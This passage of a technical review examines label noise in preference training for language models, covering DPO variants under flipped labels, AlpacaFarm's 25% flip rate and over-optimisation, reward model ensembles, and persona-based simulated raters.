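According to this judge, RW-DPO and PLC-DPO produced better answers when trained with 30% of labels flipped than DPO did when trained without those flips. Their advantage can't come mainly from identifying the flipped labels. RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of them, along with 11% to 13% of the correct labels. When 10% of labels were flipped, three quarters of its flags were on correct labels. PLC-DPO changed flipped and correct labels at the same rate, as random corrections would. Both methods also beat DPO when no flips were added. They may limit training on labels that the model fits poorly, which would help whether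 or not those labels are wrong.

The stability across flip rates appeared only after two passes through the data. After one pass, RW-DPO's win rate fell from 46.2% at 10% flips to 31.6% at 30%, and PLC-DPO's fell from 44.8% to 32.6%. Luo and colleagues explain that the model's reward gaps are not yet sharp enough at that point to guide the corrections.

The ranking reverses when the models are compared on how often they identify the better answer in clean test pairs. Models trained with cDPO and DPO did so most often (66.2% and 65.2%, averaged over the three flip rates), and those trained with RW-DPO and PLC-DPO least often (63.0% and 62.4%). Accuracy and win rate also differed in Xu and colleagues' UltraFeedback test with Pythia-1B. As flips increased to 40%, DPO's accuracy fell from 68% to 52%, while its win rate against the starting model fell only from 67% to 64%.

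#### Noise that authors design themselves

Xu et al. and Luo et al. both ran DPO, rDPO and cDPO on UltraFeedback, but the two rankings by win rate were opposite.

| Share of labels reversed | Flips that depend on features, Pythia-1B | Random flips, Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | cDPO 67.8%, DPO 60.1%, rDPO 56.7% | rDPO 49.4%, DPO 45.9%, cDPO 43.9% |
| 20% | cDPO 66.1%, DPO 56.4%, rDPO 54.9% | rDPO 46.6%, DPO 41.7%, cDPO 36.6% |
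| 30% | cDPO 66.6%, DPO 64.7%, rDPO 57.9% | rDPO 40.0%, DPO 34.5%, cDPO 29.9% |

The two columns can't be compared directly, because the first measures wins against the model before preference training and the second measures wins against a model trained with DPO. The models, judges and selection of pairs also differ, so the type of flip is only one possible cause of the reversal. It is a likely cause because rDPO's correction is exact for random flips but lacks that justification when flips depend on the pair.

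Each new method did best, or matched the best, on errors its own authors generated. FA-DPO's flips came from an error model much like the one it assumes, and RW-DPO's language-model test used only random flips, although its simulations covered other kinds. Authors naturally test a method on the problem it is meant to solve, but the resulting rankings may not hold for other kinds of error. Testing each method on the others' noise would be more informative and would take little work, since the programs that add the noise are simple.

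### Telling an error from a close call

Even a perfect method could not find all the wrong labels if each pair has only one. Suppose a logistic rater compares two options with a true gap of d, measured in log-odds (beta times the reward gap). Someone who knows d sees a single label and has to decide whether it was flipped afterwards. If flipped and unflipped labels are equally likely in advance, the best rule is to call the label flipped when it favours the worse option. Luo and colleagues show that the rule errs with probability

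1 / (1 + exp(|d|))

The rule fails exactly when the rater's own choice, before any flip, goes against the gap, because an unflipped mistake looks like a flip and a flipped mistake looks correct. Its error rate therefore equals the rater's error rate without flips, which is 50% at a gap of 0, 27% at 1, 4.7% at 3 and 0.7% at 5.

Real data sets contain more correct labels than flipped ones, which makes flips harder to identify. If 10% of labels are flipped, the odds that a label favouring the worse option is a flip are exp(d) / 9, where d is the gap between the two options. A flip is therefore more likely than not only if d is above 2.2. On closer pairs, the label is always more likely to be unflipped, so no method that sees only the gap and the label can improve accuracy by reversing it. At a gap of 5, the odds are about 16 to 1 in favour of a flip.

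These figures assume that the gap is known. A learner has to estimate it from the same noisy labels, so it will do worse, though more labels on the same pair would help. In the clear-cut simulations, RW-DPO flagged 98% of the flips when they were limited to pairs with gaps of at least 4.5, and 70% when the minimum gap was 1.5.

Finding every flip in a large data set requires gaps that grow with the logarithm of the number of pairs. If all 19,852 pairs in the fine-tuning test had a gap of 5, the best rule would misjudge about 130 of them. The gaps would have to be about 10 to reduce the expected number of mistakes to one, and many pairs of answers to ordinary questions have much smaller gaps.

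Features of the pair can get around this limit because they carry information that the label does not. If a rater reverses nine in ten labels on very long answers, length alone makes a flip nine times as likely as no flip, even when the gap is close to zero. This is why FA-DPO could recover from errors on 40% of pairs, and why training on the least similar clips helped when the experimenters knew that similarity caused the errors. Without such features, no filter can separate errors on close pairs from ordinary indecision.

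## Raters simulated with language models and added label noise

A language model can simulate a rater when prompted to choose the better of two answers. Its errors come from the model instead of a formula, so they can follow visible features of the options, as when Li and colleagues' vision models confused images that looked alike. But the experimenter no longer sets the error rate and can only compare the rater's choices with human ones. Some experimenters also reverse a share of the labels at random. AlpacaFarm popularized reversing 25%, and the reasons for choosing that share affect what experiments that use it can show.

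### The AlpacaFarm raters

Dubois and colleagues built AlpacaFarm in 2023 so that researchers could develop training methods on cheap simulated labels and then apply them to human labels. Of its 13 simulated raters, five run on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. Raters on the same model differ in their prompts, for example in the number of worked examples or the output format. The program shows each pair of answers in random order because the raters tend to favour whichever comes first.

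When labelling training data, the program also reverses each choice with probability 0.25, by replacing half the labels with coin tosses, which are wrong half the time. This also halves the cost, because the coin tosses need no language model calls.

Without the flips, the pool agreed with the majority vote of three human raters on 65% of pairs, and a fourth human agreed with that majority on 66%. Both figures may have been raised a little by how the human raters were selected. The researchers kept only crowdworkers who often agreed with the researchers' own labels, and later removed one who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time. The flips lower the pool's expected agreement with the human majority to 57.5%. Dubois and colleagues consider the noisy pool no less faithful, because uniform flips leave the underlying preferences unchanged.

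### When flips produce over-optimisation

Dubois and colleagues trained separate reward models on labels from human raters, the noisy pool and a single GPT-4 prompt without flips. They then optimised answers against these models with increasing pressure. Their methods included best-of-n, which generates n answers and returns the one with the highest learned reward, and PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

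The win rate against Davinci003 rose and then fell with human labels and with the noisy pool, which is over-optimisation. It did not fall with the single GPT-4 rater, so a researcher using only that rater would have concluded that more optimisation keeps helping. The GPT-4 rater also ranked the methods differently, putting best-of-1024 well ahead of PPO, whereas human raters preferred PPO.

Unlike the single rater, the noisy pool has varied raters and flipped labels. To separate the two effects, the researchers tested all four combinations with best-of-n.

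| Raters | No flips | 25% flips |
|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4 prompt | Win rate keeps rising | Some over-optimisation |
| Pool of 13 | Win rate keeps rising | Strongest over-optimisation |

Flips therefore caused most of the effect. Varying the prompts and models did not cause a fall on its own, but it made the fall larger when flips were present.

Flips have this effect because they make the labels much less informative. For a logistic rater, a label with a 25% chance of reversal carries at most a quarter of the information about the reward gap, so AlpacaFarm's 10,000 noisy labels carry no more information than 2,500 clean ones. Flipping 25% of the labels is equivalent to replacing half of them with coin tosses. If those could be identified, discarding them would leave 5,000 clean labels. A reward model trained on less information contains more mistakes for the optimiser to exploit.

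### How AlpacaFarm arrived at 25%

Dubois and colleagues tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate that produced over-optimisation. Reproducing over-optimisation is therefore weak evidence that the simulation's noise is realistic.

Their measurements of variability suggest that the flip rate is too high. They compared one label with the majority of three others for the same pair. Human labels differed from the majority 35% of the time, compared with 26% for the pool without flips, 43% for the pool with flips and 10% for the single GPT-4 rater. The human rate is about halfway between the pool's rates with and without flips.

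In a simple model, matching the human figure of 35% would take a flip rate of about 12%. The model assumes that on every pair, a draw from the pool gives the pool's more common answer 80% of the time. A label then differs from the majority of three others 26% of the time without added flips and 43% of the time with 25% flips, and both figures match the measured rates.

That is below the 17.5% at which the simulation showed no over-optimisation. A pool adjusted to match human variability would probably have missed the fall in quality that appeared with human labels. The calculation assumes all pairs are equally contested, which is unlikely, but the mismatch suggests random variability was not the only cause of the fall. Systematic errors may also have contributed, because the reward model can learn them and the optimiser can then exploit them. Human raters chose the longer answer 62% of the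 time and the pool 64%, and training on either kind of label made answers much longer.

### Do methods rank the same way with human labels?

The main test of AlpacaFarm was whether methods ranked the same in simulation as in a parallel experiment with human labels and human evaluation. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. The comparison covered ten systems, including four that Dubois and colleagues had not trained, such as GPT-4 and the untuned LLaMA 7B. These systems differ greatly in quality, so they are easy to rank.

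Without those four, the correlation was 0.94. With six systems, this corresponds to one swap between neighbours in the ranking, both of which had learned only from written demonstrations. Only the other four systems used preference labels, and they ranked in the same order both times.

| Method | Simulated win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
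| Expert iteration (trains on best-of-n answers) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Binary FeedME (trains on the preferred answers) | 36.6% | 37.9% |

This is encouraging, but the comparison covers only four methods, and the simulated win rates of the top two differ by only 1.8 points, about the margin of error on each (1.8 points for PPO and 1.7 for best-of-1024). The result better supports using the simulation to choose between broad approaches than between similar variants of one algorithm.

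Settings transferred less well. The best weight for PPO's penalty on moving away from the starting model was 0.02 with human labels but 0.002 in simulation. Dubois and colleagues attribute such differences to the scale of the learned rewards. The label flips probably contribute, since they leave no label more than 75% reliable. A logistic reward model that fits this reliability without memorising individual labels learns reward gaps of at most about 1.1 (ln 3), however large the true gaps are.

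Training on the noisy pool's labels also did not improve the model. When human raters compared the trained models with Davinci003, the PPO model trained on the noisy pool won 43% of the time, slightly less than the 44% of the model it started from. PPO with the single GPT-4 rater reached 50%, and PPO with human labels 55%. Of the simulated raters, the consistent GPT-4 rater is therefore the better choice for training the best model, while the noisy pool may be more useful for studying how training fails with human labels.

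### The 25% rate in research on ensembles

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used the 25% rate in a setup modelled on Gao and colleagues' experiments. The gold reward model was a 7-billion-parameter model from AlpacaFarm, trained on human preferences. It labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and the researchers then mislabelled either none or 25% of the pairs.

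They trained five reward models on the same labels, with different random seeds, and combined the five scores in three ways. The first takes the average. The second takes the lowest score. The third takes the average minus a penalty that grows with the variance of the scores. The last two are conservative because one model's mistakenly high score cannot easily raise the combined score.

With best-of-n and clean labels, none of the three rules led to over-optimisation, so the conservative rules were unnecessary. With 25% noise, the average led to over-optimisation and the conservative rules did not. The gain over a single reward model also grew, from about 30% to about 75% of the final gold score. These percentages depend on where the score's zero lies, which comparisons cannot determine. Win rates do not depend on the zero, and they barely changed. Answers chosen with the variance penalty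 beat those of a single model 57.2% of the time without noise and 58.2% with it.

With PPO, the conservative rules reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a penalty for moving the policy away from its starting point. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which substantially reduced performance. The ensembles also helped at a noise rate of 35%.

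Coste and colleagues justify the noise in their main text as realistic, because human annotators often disagree about 25% of the time or more. In an appendix, they add that they used noise when reproducing Gao and colleagues' results because over-optimisation was otherwise hard to observe within the range of best-of-n they could feasibly run. That is a legitimate reason to add noise, but the size of an effect made visible this way is weak evidence of its size with human raters.

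#### From disagreement to a flip rate

If two raters share a reward and err independently at the same rate, a 25% disagreement rate means that each errs on only about 15% of pairs. Raters who each err 25% of the time disagree on 37.5% of pairs. Coste and colleagues also cite agreement rates of 60% to 75%, which correspond to error rates of about 28% and 15%. Their 25% flip rate is therefore possible but near the noisy end of the range.

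Even 15% may be too high a rate for uniform flips, because the calculation treats all disagreement as error. Zhang and colleagues traced most disagreement between annotators to other causes. If some raters want different things, for example, less of the disagreement is due to error. Disagreement is also concentrated on particular pairs, whereas the added flips are equally likely on obvious and close pairs.

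Shared errors could push the estimate the other way. When two raters make the same mistake on a pair, they agree, so their disagreement rate understates how often they are wrong. The disagreement rate alone therefore cannot justify any particular flip rate.

### Other noise, other measures

Two studies from 2026 found that their results changed little when they made the labels noisier. Both studies used different noise from AlpacaFarm's and measured different outcomes.

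Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs. They studied how the highest gold reward an optimiser can reach grows with the number of labelled pairs, M. Their theory predicts growth in proportion to the square root of log M, which increases by a factor of only 1.4 when M goes from 600 to 300,000.

They then replaced the oracle labels with labels sampled from the logistic choice model with beta = 1. This changed 33.6% of the labels, and the predicted trend persisted. For the smallest reward model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward with clean labels and 95.1% with noisy ones. Growth proportional to log M fitted the noisy-label results slightly better (95.4%), so the experiment did not distinguish the two formulas. The researchers suggest that the predicted pattern needs more comparisons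 to emerge clearly from noisy labels. They did not test noisy labels on their largest reward model, with 4 billion parameters.

The noise in this study reversed more labels than AlpacaFarm's, but each wrong label probably did less damage. Logistic errors are rare on pairs with a large quality gap, whereas AlpacaFarm's uniform flips reverse those pairs as often as any others. If the gaps followed a normal distribution centred on zero, an error rate of 33.6% would imply a standard deviation of only about 1, and most of the reversed labels would be on pairs of similar quality.

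The studies also measured different outcomes. Aouad and colleagues recorded the highest gold reward at any level of optimisation and fitted a curve to those peaks. A trend in the peaks can persist even if noise lowers all of them or makes quality fall faster afterwards. Their result shows that the curve keeps the same form under logistic noise, which is compatible with AlpacaFarm's finding that label flips determine whether quality falls within the range tested.

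*Beyond Binary Preferences* trained reward models on human labels with seven levels, from −3 (the first answer is significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). It corrupted 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the labels in one of two ways.

In the first, a corrupted label moved up or down by one level. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of pairs with known better answers, stayed between 80.8% and 84.6% even when every label had moved, compared with 84.3% without corruption. But a shift of one level cannot reverse a preference. It can turn a slight preference into a tie, or a tie into a slight preference, and otherwise it changes only the strength. The test therefore shows that the model tolerates badly calibrated raters, but not whether it tolerates raters who choose the wrong answer.

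In the second, a corrupted label became a random draw from the seven levels. Three of those levels favour the other answer and one is a tie, so corrupting 25% of labels reverses only about 11% of preferences and turns about 4% into ties.

| Labels redrawn at random | Preferences reversed | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
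| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

The paper concludes that performance at 25% corruption matches the clean baseline. That is true on the second benchmark, RM-Bench, but accuracy on RewardBench fell by almost 4 points. Variation between training runs may explain part of the drop, since accuracy under the shifts rose by the same amount when the share of shifted labels increased from 75% to 100%.

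The study measured only how often reward models picked the better answer in a benchmark, and did not train a policy on them. Benchmark pairs are fixed, whereas an optimiser searches for answers that the reward model overrates. A reward model could therefore lose little benchmark accuracy and still be much easier to exploit, the failure that label flips exposed in AlpacaFarm.

| Experiment | Preferences reversed | What the researchers measured | Effect of the noise |
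|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues | 25%, uniform | Win rate as optimisation increases | Quality rises and then falls instead of only rising |
| Coste and colleagues | 25%, uniform | Gold reward as optimisation increases | Averaging an ensemble no longer prevents over-optimisation |
| Aouad and colleagues | 33.6%, mostly on close pairs | Highest gold reward for each number of labels | Same trend, looser fit |
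| *Beyond Binary Preferences* | 11% to 43%, uniform | Accuracy on fixed benchmarks | Small loss at 11%, no better than chance at 43% |

### Personas

Another way to vary language-model raters is to describe a person, called a persona, in the prompt and ask the model to answer as that person would. AlpacaFarm came close to this with two GPT-4 raters, one prompted to prefer long answers and the other short ones. But most of the variety in its pool of raters came from the three underlying models, and raters that used the same model gave similar labels.

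Personas seem to vary less than people do. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) compared four language models with 3,200 people from 16 demographic groups. When the models answered as members of a group, their answers were less diverse than those of real members. For some groups, they were also closer to outsiders' imitations of the group than to what its members wrote.

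More detailed descriptions do not fully solve the problem. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Development*, Peng, Gui and colleagues built personas of individual people from their earlier answers to long questionnaires. Across 19 new studies, the personas' answers had a correlation of only about 0.2 with those people's own answers. This was better than the correlation for personas built from demographic facts alone, but accuracy was no better, at about 75%.

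These studies used surveys and behavioural experiments, so they are only indirect evidence about raters who compare answers. If the same pattern holds for comparisons, personas will disagree with each other too little. They may also make the same mistakes, since Hossain and colleagues found correlated errors even among judges built on different language models.

Random flips can raise disagreement among simulated raters to the human level, but it is a different kind of disagreement. A person with an unusual preference disagrees with others on the same pairs each time, whereas a rater with random flips can give different answers to the same pair. AlpacaFarm's measure of variability compares each label with the majority of the other labels, so it cannot distinguish a random flip from a lasting preference. To tell them apart, an experimenter would need to have each rater label some pairs twice,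 then compare both the repeat answers and the differences between raters with the same measurements from people.
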